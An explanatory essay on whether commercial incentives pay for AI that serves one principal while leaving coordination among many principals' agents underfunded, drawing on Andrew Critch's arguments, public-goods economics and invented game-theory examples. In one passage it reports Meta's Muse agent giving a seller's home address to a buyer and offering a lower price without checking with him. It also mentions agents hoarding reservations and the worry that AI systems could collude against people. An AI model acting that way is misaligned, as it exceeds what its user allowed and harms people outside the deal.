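# Do market incentives fund AI that serves one principal and neglect coordination among many?

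## What is the difference between serving one principal and coordinating many?

Multi-principal coordination is the problem of getting AI systems that act for different people or organisations (their principals) to reach outcomes that all the principals can accept. It is related to the better-known problem of AI alignment, which in its most common form is about making one AI system do what its one user wants. Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to work on that form of alignment, because customers pay for it. Some researchers, including the mathematician Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, infer that the market will provide alignment with a single customer, but that research on coordination will stay short of money and people because it is a public good that also helps companies which paid nothing towards it.

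### Two shoppers and a shop

A shop has two portable heaters left during a cold week. Ana and Ben each need one. Each has a personal AI agent, a program that can browse the web, send messages and pay, and has told it to get a heater before the weekend as cheaply as it can. The shop has its own sales agent, which it has told to get a good price for the stock. One heater each would suit everybody. But while Ana's agent haggles, it asks the shop to reserve both heaters, because a reservation is free and a spare protects Ana if the first is faulty. The shop's agent agrees, since a customer who reserves two may buy two. Ben's agent arrives a few seconds later and finds none available. Ana buys one heater and releases the other a week later, when the weather has warmed, and the shop still hasn't sold it by spring.

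All three agents worked properly and followed their instructions, but Ben still spent the week cold while a heater he would gladly have bought sat in the stockroom.

Products that could do what this scene describes went on sale in autumn 2026. Muse, which Meta launched on 8 September, can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) gives the examples of selling a car for more and lowering a bill, and says Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything. By November people in the US and Canada had downloaded it 11 million times, according to The Week's *Muse*. OpenAI released its own personal agents, Dots, later in September, and on 2 December began opening them to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reported. A Dot can start a price-match refund or complete a purchase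 once its user approves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also says each Dot will soon get an email address, which would presumably let another person's agent write to it.

Sellers have agents too. When a shopper picks a Walmart product inside Google's assistant Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*. The two agents don't yet bargain with each other, but other agents have done so on a small scale. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* describes a December 2025 experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let agents built on its model Claude buy and sell belongings for 69 of its employees.

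The scarce stock is also real. In a New York Times column, which The Indian Express ran as *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*, the writer asked both Muse and Dots to book a table at Sun Moon Studio, a 12-seat restaurant in Oakland, California. Both failed repeatedly before the Dot got a table for late November. Both agents served the same person, so the column does not show a conflict between two principals. But other people had taken every slot the writer had tried for earlier, and anyone else who wanted the November table could not have it.

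Agents like these meet in places that other people control. Meta runs each Muse on a separate computer in the cloud, which it says no one else's agent can reach, so Muse has to meet other agents on a shop's website, in an inbox or over the phone. Whoever controls that place can refuse access. The Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse from its site, while Shopify, which runs the software behind many online shops, announced that Muse could check out at all of its stores.

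### Principals and delegation

A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts. In the heater story, the principals are Ana, Ben and the shop. Delegation means that one or more principals hand decisions to one or more AI systems. The term is central to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a research agenda on how technical work might lower the risk that AI leads to human extinction. Critch and Krueger preferred to describe the relationship as humans delegating so that no argument would depend on whether an AI system has a perspective of its own.

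In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a 2020 podcast interview, Critch also objected to the idea that there is a single set of human values and a single thing called AI that has to conform to it. Some people would accept a 1% chance of dying in exchange for a doubled lifespan, and others would refuse. An AI system can be aligned with either kind of person, but when one decision binds both, "aligned" has no clear meaning until somebody decides how the two views should count. The concept of delegation already covers such cases, because people are used to boards that delegate through a chief executive to a staff, and to committees whose members come from different countries with different instructions.

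Single-principal alignment means getting an AI system to do what its one principal wants. It can fail in ordinary ways. Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026) reports that, without Robb's knowledge, Muse struck a deal, gave the buyer his home address and, when the buyer turned up late at night, sent a message saying Robb was there. For another item, it suggested that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Muse shared the address partly because Robb had given it standing permission to use his Marketplace profile. He had assumed it would still check with him first.

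Although that sale involved two parties, the problem was that Muse served its own principal badly, and Meta could fix that by changing Muse alone. In the heater story, Ana's agent served her well, and no change that Ana would want for her own sake would get Ben his heater. Multi-principal coordination covers cases like Ana and Ben's, and coordination research is work on methods for handling them: ways for agents to bargain, make commitments that others can rely on, let each other check what they are going to do, and protect people who have no part in the negotiation.

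### One or many humans, one or many AI systems

Critch and Krueger classify delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems, in that order, so "single/multi" means one human and several systems.

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **One human stakeholder** | *Single/single:* Ana tells her agent to find a heater. | *Single/multi:* Ana runs a team of agents, one comparing prices while another reads reviews. |
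| **Several human stakeholders** | *Multi/single:* three flatmates share one agent and disagree about what it should spend. | *Multi/multi:* Ana's agent, Ben's agent and the shop's agent deal over the last two heaters. |

Critch and Krueger's own example of the multi/multi cell is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged. They attribute it to the trading algorithms of competing firms acting on the same market.

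A "single human stakeholder" in this scheme can be an institution, if it is organised and united enough that an AI system can treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open the research question of when that holds. The shop in the example is one principal as long as its owner and its manager agree about prices. If they disagree, the sales agent is in a multi/single case, even though its code is the same.

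The cells in such a table are also less stable than they look. Critch and Krueger propose a "multiplicity thesis": soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will have reasons to seek a share of control over it, and its creators or their rivals will have reasons to replicate it. They had much more powerful systems in mind than shopping assistants, but rivals have quickly entered the market for assistants too. Within weeks of Muse's launch, OpenAI was selling Dots and Anthropic was testing an agent called Duet.

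### Whose agents are they?

AI systems can be said to "work together" in ways that have little to do with coordination among many principals. A company may run a fleet of agents that divide up a job. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reported in September that OpenAI envisions letting one user control a team of Dots. Parts of the engineering will be hard, because agents can duplicate each other's work or act on stale information. But in both cases, all the agents have the same principal. When two of them get in each other's way, that principal bears the consequences and has the authority to tell both what to do.

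One AI may also serve many users, in two ways. Each user may have a separate agent, as with Muse, which has millions of users whose agents run on separate machines. As long as those agents don't affect each other, this is the single/single case repeated many times. Users may also share one assistant. OpenAI describes Dots that act as a teammate across a whole organisation and, for finance teams, gather each department's budget and flag discrepancies. Departments can want different things from such an assistant, so their interests may conflict, but whoever configures the shared system can write a rule for whose request takes priority.

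Agents of different principals have no such common superior. Ana can instruct her own agent but not Ben's, and the shop can instruct neither, though it can turn both away. Only dealings of this kind raise the problem of multi-principal coordination. They belong to the multi/multi cell, which also includes cases where a group of people jointly owns a set of agents and no agent belongs to any one member.

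The number of principals doesn't depend on who made the software. If Ana and Ben both use Muse, the same company built both agents on the same model, but the agents serve two people who want the same heater. The columnist who had Muse and a Dot try to get one restaurant table was using products from two fierce competitors, but was the only principal.

### Costs that fall on someone else

An externality is a harm or benefit to people who are not party to a transaction. Critch uses pollution as an example. When Alice drives to work or takes a flight, the exhaust harms everyone, including her. Her own share of the harm is tiny, so the trip is worth it to her even though the total harm exceeds her gain. Everyone else is in the same position, so each person pollutes, and the atmosphere ends up polluted even though nobody wants that.

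The heaters have the same structure, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that Ana and Ben would each pay up to $100 for a heater, that the shop can return an unsold one to its supplier for $60, and that haggling ends at $80. Each sale is then worth $20 to the buyer and $20 to the shop. Suppose also that a spare on reserve is worth $5 to the shopper who has it, and that the two agents are equally likely to reach the shop first. On average, the three principals gain the following.

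| | Ben's agent reserves one | Ben's agent tries to reserve both |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's agent reserves one** | Ana $20, Ben $20, shop $40 | Ana $10, Ben $22.50, shop $30 |
| **Ana's agent tries to reserve both** | Ana $22.50, Ben $10, shop $30 | Ana $12.50, Ben $12.50, shop $20 |

Whatever Ben's agent does, Ana is $2.50 better off if her agent tries for both heaters. If Ben's agent tries for only one, her $2.50 gain costs Ben $10 and the shop another $10. Ben faces the same choice, so if each agent does the best it can for its own principal, they end up in the bottom right-hand corner, where each shopper expects $12.50 instead of the $20 they would expect if both agents tried for only one heater. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Critch applies the term to countries that keep burning fossil fuels because whichever stops first falls behind.

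The figures are based on the assumption that Ana cares only about her own heater. If she were more considerate, an equally obedient agent would reserve just one. Ana can restrain only her own agent, but the shop could solve the problem by limiting each customer to one heater, which would bind both agents.

Restaurants already face this problem. When a diner's agent checks for free tables all day, the burden falls almost entirely on the booking service and other diners. One New York venture capitalist lost access to the booking platform Resy after an agent called Instinct had queried it "hundreds of times every hour of the day" for him, according to a CNN report cited in Hindustan Times' *The keys to your accounts*. In Britain, where Muse arrived in November 2026, some restaurateurs have gone back to taking bookings by telephone because agents can take every free table online. A co-owner of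 the London restaurant Bouchon Racine answers the phone himself from eleven every morning, according to The Insider's *Британские рестораны возвращаются к бронированию по телефону из-за ИИ-агентов*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. Diners who liked booking online now have to phone too, even if they have never used an agent.

These harms are small, but Critch is interested in externalities because of a much larger one. He thinks that if AI leads to human extinction, it will most likely be through side effects of interactions between systems that have different designers or stakeholders and weren't designed to interact well enough.

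### What "neglected" means

Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance, so a count of researchers cannot establish it alone. Fifty people would be a lot for a problem that leaves a few diners without tables, but very few for one that could end in catastrophe. Two people who agree on the count can still disagree about whether coordination is neglected, because they disagree about how bad uncoordinated AI systems could get. Neglect also doesn't show that more effort would achieve anything, since some problems get little work because nobody knows how to start.

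In the interview, Critch more loosely calls problems neglected if they are hard and nobody can make money by solving them. But he makes an important distinction between problems that are neglected only for now and those that will stay neglected. In 2020 he put transparency, meaning techniques that let engineers understand what their AI systems are doing, in the first group. Companies were not yet competing over it, but he expected them to within ten years. He put cooperation between AI systems with different stakeholders in the second group. That is a forecast about what companies will find worth paying for, and a count of today's researchers could at most confirm that cooperation is neglected now.

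## What is the argument that markets fund one and neglect the other?

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Critch predicted that alignment would not be neglected "because it's so profitable". Most businesses sell to one customer at a time, whether a person or a company, so they have a strong incentive to make their AI do what that customer wants if they can.

Critch never set the argument out as a numbered list. Combining the interview with his November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), gives roughly these steps:

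1. Companies profit from AI that does what its customer wants, so they will pay for single-principal alignment whether or not anyone worries about extinction.
2. Problems that are both hard and unprofitable stay neglected, and getting AI systems with different stakeholders to cooperate is one of them.
3. When the systems of several companies cause harm together, no company has the job of preventing it, so public anger does not push anyone to act.
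4. AI is more likely to cause extinction through failures of that kind than through one system disobeying its owner.
5. An extra researcher does more good on an important problem that others will leave alone than on one that others will solve anyway.

Therefore, someone who wants to reduce the risk of extinction, and would be equally good at either kind of work, should choose coordination.

People can accept much of this argument and still reject its conclusion. In a comment on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that the choice of which problem to work on also depends on how hard each one is, and on whether work on coordination can make progress before alignment has reached some milestone. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, agreed that companies have strong incentives to solve alignment. Mainly for that reason, he put the risk of an existentially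 bad alignment failure at only 10% even if nobody made a special effort to prevent one. But he was much more optimistic than Critch that ordinary governance would handle the remaining problems, so he disagreed about which risk was the bigger worry.

### Why companies would pay for alignment

Critch's first example was robustness, the ability of a system to keep working when conditions change. A self-driving car that learned on dry roads has to cope with rain, or at least notice that it can't and pull over. Critch saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about this. One more idea about robustness from a safety researcher would therefore hardly change the risk of extinction.

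Critch sees alignment in much the same way. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter introduced the concept to AI research in 2002, in a conference paper about aligning a software agent's values with its user's, but academics took little notice. Critch thinks this was because AI wasn't yet very profitable. Once it was, companies needed to make it do what customers wanted, and he thinks alignment research took off because of that need, not because of worries about extinction.

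Commercial demand may explain why alignment research grew, but some of the early work came from people who had no product to sell. Critch's post also lists a 2014 research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and he describes their motive as serving all of humanity.

Lucas Perry, the interviewer, was puzzled by the claim that companies would solve alignment, since their systems often serve many people. Critch replied that he meant only alignment with one person, or with one institution that has a single goal such as profit. He did not expect commerce to make AI technology as a whole good for humanity as a whole.

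### Why nobody would have the job

Critch's example of a problem that is "both hard and not profitable" is brokering a peace treaty between Uber's self-driving cars and Waymo's. He thought this fairly manageable within one country, where the government could make all the cars follow the same rules, or the companies could agree on principles through the Partnership on AI, a largely American body. Internationally, no central regulator can impose the rules. Critch also thinks the technical problem is harder, because specifying rules that keep many independently run systems within safe limits is mathematically more difficult than constraining a single system.

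He compared the failures he has in mind to a patient getting a large bill for seeing a neurologist because nobody obtained the insurer's authorisation. The administrator could have asked for it, the doctor could have noticed it was missing, and the patient could have phoned the insurer. None of them wanted this, and it's hard to say whose fault it was.

If one company's powerful AI system causes harm, everybody knows who to be angry with, and Critch expects the anger to grow as the companies' power becomes more obvious. He thinks many thousands of people could spend their careers on the kinds of safety that companies are accountable for. In the heater example, by contrast, neither agent's maker has a fault to fix.

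The medical bill example shows how a harm can persist although everyone involved dislikes it, but it gives no reason to think such a harm could end in extinction. For that, Critch relies on two further ideas. The first is that people need many physical conditions that machines can do without, such as breathable air, so an economy run by machines could keep going while it destroyed those conditions. The second is that people underestimate how complicated the behaviour of many interacting systems can become. Both ideas are plausible, but they don't yield a probability, and Critch was not very precise about one at this stage. In comments he added to the post in 2021, he attributed "the plurality" of the risk to problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators, and elsewhere "the majority" to a similar class of failures.

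His advice to researchers was correspondingly modest. He would tell someone indifferent between robustness and transparency to choose transparency, and someone indifferent between transparency and delegation with many stakeholders to choose delegation, provided they could make progress on it and wouldn't wreck their career. He was happy for people to work on alignment if they found it a good way to learn how to think about larger risks. He didn't expect research alone to be enough. He thought if humanity gets through the next 60 years with AI, it will be because people who care about extinction hold power in the institutions that govern how the world uses AI.

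### What companies would solve now, later or never

Critch grouped problems by when he expected companies to have commercial incentives to solve them. Companies already had those incentives in 2020 for robustness and preference learning, which means working out what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. He thought fairness and accountability might join transparency in a later wave, once companies could make money by getting them right and weren't just afraid of getting them wrong. The last group was "stuff that the global capitalism never got to", mainly how companies and governments with very strong AI systems compete and cooperate with one another.

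In the November post, Critch scored ten areas of research for neglect in 2015 and 2020, and forecast their scores for 2030. A high score out of ten means technical progress is far short of what he thinks is needed. The scores do not measure popularity, though he notes that it can predict progress.

| Research area | What it studies | 2015 | 2020 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | What people want, in a form an AI system can use | 5 | 1 | 0 |
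| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems together by trial and error | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keeping systems reliable when conditions change | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability | Making an AI system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Keeping automated decisions fair, by various definitions | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines, usually robots, deal with each other | 5 | 4 | 3 |
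| Side-effect minimisation | Stopping systems from doing damage while they pursue a goal | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms that turn individual views into group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of what agents are and how they decide | 9 | 8 | 7 |

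Critch calls the scores "entirely subjective" and wrote the post with essentially no deference to other researchers' judgement. The scores are therefore not evidence that his expectations were right.

He also forecast less neglect in these scores than in the interview. Every score drops from 2020 to 2030, including those for areas that deal most directly with groups of people. He expected computational social choice to become more popular as people pressed technology companies over decisions that affect whole societies. For accountability, the only area he placed in the multi/multi cell, he forecast a drop from 7 to 5. Cooperation between different stakeholders' AI systems, which he had just told Perry would stay neglected, has no separate row because he scored only areas in which groups of researchers were already publishing.

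He expected agent foundations to be the most neglected area in 2030. He classed it as involving one AI system and no human stakeholder, and he credited MIRI's small staff with about half of the world's progress in it. If he is right, a problem can stay neglected without involving many principals, presumably because it is hard and offers little to sell.

The multi-agent reinforcement learning row is the most important for understanding the claim, because the field involves several AI systems and yet its score falls to zero. Critch expected the field to keep growing because an AI system can learn a lot by practising against others. He thought companies would mostly use the results to run fleets of fast-interacting machines, and he doubted that the field would become more "civic-minded". So he was predicting that companies would neglect the part of multi-agent research that protects people outside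 the fleet, not all of it. He thought the projects most likely to help were those in which agents that train separately, for competing goals, learn to cooperate, but he worried that even this could help machines collude against people.

Side-effect minimisation raises the same concern. An AI system can harm its own user by mistake, harm someone else by acting alone, or cause harm through its interactions with another system. Critch thinks harm from interactions between systems is the hardest to prevent. He expected research on it to lag because it is easier in most legal systems to punish a harm that has one responsible party.

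Interpretability is evidence against this argument. Critch put it in the single/single cell and expected companies to pay for it, since engineers who understand their own systems can develop products faster. But he also rated it among the areas most helpful for preventing extinction, partly because institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another, and it is easier to cooperate with an institution whose workings are visible. If he is right, companies will, for their own reasons, do some of the work that coordination needs. He warned, however, that he might lose enthusiasm for the field if all of its work served commercial or military goals.

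### What would change Critch's mind

In 2021 Critch argued with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who thought companies might try hard to align their systems and still fail. Critch wrote that he would advise extra researchers to work on alignment instead if "trillion-dollar tech companies stop trying to make their systems do what they want". He did not expect that to happen, given how the economy and the technology industry work.

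Critch's condition is very demanding because it depends on whether companies try to align their systems, not on whether they succeed. If every large company tried and failed, the condition would still not be met, though the world would badly need more alignment research. A better test of his first step would be whether alignment keeps up with what AI systems can do.

In the same exchange he narrowed his advice further, to newcomers who care about extinction, particularly those who would otherwise work on making AI more capable. He did not want Christiano or other alignment researchers to switch, since the companies still needed them.

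### Critch's view in 2024

Critch later gave much more exact estimates in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), where he put the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at about 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to humanity losing control of one of the first systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do whatever people can, and thought most of that danger would come before 2030. He attributed the other 50 points to people gradually handing over the economy to AI afterwards, mostly between 2030 and 2040. On these figures, even if humanity keeps control of the first AGI systems, it has less than a one in four chance of surviving what follows.

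The first step of Critch's argument is consistent with his 35% estimate, because companies can work hard on controlling their systems and still fail catastrophically. He wrote that loss of control was "much less neglected" than when he started to worry about it, but he didn't claim that it was solved.

Critch calls the gradual danger "industrial dehumanization". Mining, construction, manufacturing and freight can serve machines as well as people, while healthcare, farming and education mostly serve people. He expects the industries that machines need to grow until they can sustain themselves without humans, as the others shrink. In 2020 he described failures that nobody wants, but he now expects 1% to 10% of people to tolerate the change knowingly, some because they are short-sighted or selfish and some because they think AI should replace humanity. Obedient AI would not prevent this, because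 some of the people giving the orders would not mind the result. Better bargaining methods would presumably help only in part, for the same reason.

His account of neglect also changed. He now compared problems by how much attention they received in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, rather than by what companies would pay for. He recalled concluding in about 2015 or 2016 that risks from many AI systems would be more neglected than risks from one because they are harder to turn into definite problems that someone can work on. This reason has little to do with profit, and it would matter less if someone found a good way to define the problems.

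Critch first tried to address these risks through game theory, then through video-game environments in which characters look after each other. By 2024 he was working mainly on a for-profit healthcare start-up, HealthcareAgents.com, with Jaan Tallinn and Nick Hay, though he still spent a day to a day and a half a week on the problem of controlling AI. He hopes that strong industries that care for people will have a commercial interest in policies that keep people alive. He also likes healthcare because developers there must work out how AI can look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent.

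Someone who expected commerce to neglect the biggest risk later started a company to reduce it. He wanted to give more businesses a reason to care whether humans survive, and was not claiming that coordination research had become profitable. Still, his decision suggests that what is profitable can change, and that people who worry about a neglected problem can try to bring about that change.

### Who else makes the argument

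Many researchers now say that aligning each AI system with its own principal is not enough, but fewer say that companies will leave the rest undone. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), an article on law and AI, warns that a focus on one agent and one person "might miss the mark" as more people and groups use agents. It also quotes Anwar and colleagues, who argued earlier that safety among many agents will take deliberate effort. But its legal examples include one agent with many principals, a trustee who has to be impartial between several beneficiaries. The article also does not argue there that commercial incentives cause the gap.

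Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) come closest to restating this argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems. They argue that many risks from interacting agents are collective action problems, like the prisoner's dilemma over the heaters, and therefore expect private companies to do too little about these risks unless the companies agree on common rules. The report has several dozen contributors, who do not all endorse every claim in it.

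Hammond and colleagues are more specific than Critch about what companies will fund. They expect developers to pay for protocols that let agents communicate, because these make agents more useful and bring in revenue. They expect too little spending on tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents, and suggest that governments may need to help with these. On this view, companies would neglect only the coordination work that doesn't improve their own products.

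They also explain the lack of research so far without mentioning profit. Systems of many advanced agents were still rare when they wrote, and even single agents had many unsolved problems. The rarity was temporary and already fading by late 2026, when millions of people had personal agents. The unsolved problems of single agents could occupy researchers for much longer. Coordination would then be neglected because alignment is going badly, whereas Critch expects it to be neglected even if alignment goes well.

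More recent statements mostly describe the gap without explaining it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers do not currently train agents based on language models to handle strategic interactions with competing agents. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning have found ways to make cooperation more reliable, but nobody has yet applied these to the most advanced AI systems. This fits Critch's expectation that the field would advance without becoming civic-minded, although the techniques may also just be hard to transfer.

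Companies have begun to describe the problem in similar terms. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) acknowledges that the company spent the past decade making individual models more capable, helpful and safe. It announces a call for research proposals, worth up to $10 million and funded jointly with the Cooperative AI Foundation and others. The foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, which sets out the call, notes that most current multi-agent systems still work for one principal, but that agents of different principals are starting to interact on shared digital infrastructure. The sum is tiny for a company of Google's size. Still, the simple version of the argument, that companies pay only for what their own customers want, does not explain why a company that builds agents would help fund research that can benefit its rivals.

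## Why might no company pay for research that would benefit all of them?

A company that pays for research recovers the cost through its own sales. If its rivals can use the findings for free, their customers benefit too, but the company earns nothing from those customers. The company can therefore lose money on research that is worth far more than it costs.

### Public goods and appropriability

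A good is public if one person's use leaves no less of it for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he can't stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, and her use takes nothing from him. A film in a cinema has only the first property, because an extra viewer usually takes nothing from the others but the cinema can turn away people without tickets. Economists call this a club good. Technology can turn a public good into a club good, as it did when broadcasters became able to shut out listeners who hadn't paid.

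Research can be a public good or a club good. Suppose a developer finds a way for shopping agents to settle who gets scarce stock without revealing their principals' budgets. Every developer can use the method if it is published, but it is closer to a club good if the developer that found it can patent it or keep it secret.

Appropriability is the share of an innovation's benefit that its funder can capture as revenue. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), the economist Kenneth Arrow gave several reasons why this share is low for research. Buyers can't judge what a finding is worth until they know it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. Anyone who buys it can pass it on at almost no cost. Employees take what they know to other firms, and a product often reveals the idea behind it.

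Patents help only in part. In Arrow's example, tests show that a metal resists high heat. The tests benefit every manufacturer that uses the metal for this reason, any inventor they prompt to test related metals, and anyone who uses what that inventor finds. No patent law could make all of them pay for the tests. Arrow concluded that a market economy will spend too little on research, particularly on basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. Risk makes the shortfall worse, because an inventor can't buy full insurance against failure without losing much of the incentive to succeed. If a company does manage to charge for its findings, too few people will use them.

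Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. He pointed out that basic research often proves useful in fields far from where it began, so a company with many lines of business is more likely to have a use for the results. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019) quotes his example of the chemical company Du Pont. It let a chemist named Carothers explore a new field with no practical aim because it expected to have a use for almost any breakthrough there, and his work led to nylon.

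In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), Nelson admitted that he had been wrong to assume companies couldn't patent basic science. He also no longer thought market failure was enough to explain universities and public laboratories, because they have traditions and purposes of their own. This second point limits what Critch's argument can show, since a university might do coordination research even if no company would pay for it.

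### How much leaks to other companies?

Economists call the knowledge that reaches other firms a spillover. It is hard to measure because a company can learn from a rival's research but can also lose customers to the rival's better product. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separated the two effects by comparing firms that work on similar technologies with firms that sell in the same markets. It found that research and development (R&D) by American firms was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firms that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with data up to 2015 and estimated a return of 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm.

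A 13.6% return still gives companies a reason to invest in research. American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, according to *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020). Companies evidently don't need to capture most of the benefit, as long as what they capture exceeds the cost.

Companies seem to hold back on research when the benefit goes to competitors. Arora and colleagues linked the scientific papers of 3,807 American companies to patents that cited them between 1980 and 2015. Companies published more research when their own patents drew on it, and less when their rivals' patents did, though the researchers don't claim to have proved causation. In 1990, corporate patents were as likely to cite the company's own science as a rival's, but by 2015 citations by rivals were twice as common,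 according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). In one well-known case, Apple and Microsoft used discoveries from Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory that Xerox had failed to turn into products, although Xerox did earn a lot from the laboratory's work on laser printers.

Critch's argument is about which research companies choose, and there is evidence that spillovers distort that choice too. Using data on French firms from 2000 to 2006, Akcigit and colleagues estimated that companies fail to capture 68% of the spillovers from basic research into other industries. In their model, the economy spends nearly the right total on research but too much of it on applied work, so subsidising all research equally would do little good. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu (2023) also found evidence that markets misdirect innovation in industrial automation, healthcare and energy.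 These studies make it plausible that AI companies would favour research that helps mainly their own customers, but neither measured research on coordination between AI agents, so they can't show how large the effect is.

### Ten developers and two projects

In an invented example, ten developers of AI agents each have a tenth of the market. When a project makes a developer's agents more useful, the developer can raise its prices enough to capture 75% of the benefit to its own customers, but it captures none of the benefit to other developers' customers. Each developer is considering two projects, with costs and benefits in millions of dollars.

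| | Alignment project | Coordination project |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | 12 | 12 |
| **Benefit to the funder's own customers** | 20 | 4 |
| **Benefit to other developers' customers** | 0 | 36 |
| **Funder's revenue** | 15 | 3 |
| **Funder's profit or loss** | 3 profit | 9 loss |
| **Total benefit minus cost** | 8 | 28 |

The alignment project makes a developer's agents better at following instructions, and the developer keeps the method to itself. The project costs 12 and earns the developer 15, so the developer goes ahead. The coordination project publishes a method that reduces wasteful conflict between everyone's agents. It would do more good than the alignment project, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose 9.

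A larger developer might pay. If its share of the market is *s*, its customers receive 40*s* of the benefit and it captures 75% of that, or 30*s*. This covers the cost of 12 if the developer has at least 40% of the market. A more valuable project would also find a funder. With ten equal developers, any one of them would break even by funding the project alone if the total benefit were 160 instead of 40.

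The ten could also share the cost. If each paid 1.2, each would earn 3 and make a profit of 1.8. But if one developer stays out and the other nine go ahead, each of the nine pays about 1.33 and makes a profit of about 1.67, while the one that stayed out keeps the full 3. Each developer would therefore like the others to pay, and if enough of them wait for that, the fund never starts.

The developers could agree that nobody pays unless all ten sign. A developer that refused would then get nothing instead of 1.8, so it should sign. But the other nine would still profit from going ahead without it, and the holdout knows this. The threat to cancel is convincing only when the group is small. Five developers would pay 2.4 each and make 0.6, but if one of them left, the other four would only break even. So about half of the developers will probably pay for a method that all of them use. Coordination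 can still get funded in this example, but the funding depends on a bargain that each developer has a reason to avoid.

A shared fund may also explain why Google contributes to research that its rivals can use. In the example, a developer that would not pay 12 alone would pay up to 3 if the project depended on its contribution.

People in experiments are more generous than pure self-interest would suggest. In a typical experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ten students each receive €10 and secretly choose how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally. If all ten give everything, each leaves with €20, but a student who gives nothing while the other nine give everything leaves with €28. Groups usually contribute between 40% and 60% of what they could. They contribute less as the game goes on, and more if they can talk face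 to face. Companies may be less generous than students because they answer to shareholders, but there are few large AI developers and their leaders can easily talk to each other.

### Free research can go unused

Even if a university pays the 12 and gives the coordination method away, each developer must still decide whether to build it into its agents. That decision depends on what happens to a developer that adopts the method when others don't.

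The first example is a method that stops agents from reserving more stock than their principals need, as Ana's agent did when it reserved a spare heater. The table gives the payoffs for two developers, with A's first.

| | **B's agents show restraint** | **B's agents don't** |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agents show restraint** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A's agents don't** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one over the heaters. A and B each do better by 1 without the method, whatever the other does. So neither will use it, even though it costs nothing and works perfectly, and both end up with 2 instead of the 3 they could have had.

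Now take a common format in which agents can prove whom they represent and sign binding offers.

| | **B adopts the format** | **B doesn't** |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts the format** | 4, 4 | 1, 2 |
| **A doesn't** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer that adopts the format alone gets 1, because it has paid to install something that no other agent understands. But if B adopts it, A gets 4 by adopting it too and 2 by staying out. Once both have adopted it, neither wants to leave. If A thinks B will adopt the format with probability *p*, A expects 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from adopting and 2 from not adopting, so it should adopt whenever *p* is above one third. In the restraint game, no value of *p* makes restraint the better choice for A.

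The format has a network effect: like a telephone, it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Markets often handle such cases well. A large developer can adopt the format first, or several can announce a date together, and because everybody gains, nobody has to police the agreement. This supports Hammond and colleagues' expectation that developers will pay for communication protocols. Success isn't guaranteed, because developers don't want to go first and each may prefer its own format.

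In the restraint game, by contrast, something has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 1 for grabbing stock would be enough, and so would a shop's limit of one heater per customer. Developers might also restrain themselves if they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose each will permanently abandon restraint once the other has grabbed stock. Grabbing then gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so restraint does at least as well as grabbing if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. But this works only if each developer can see what the other's agents did.

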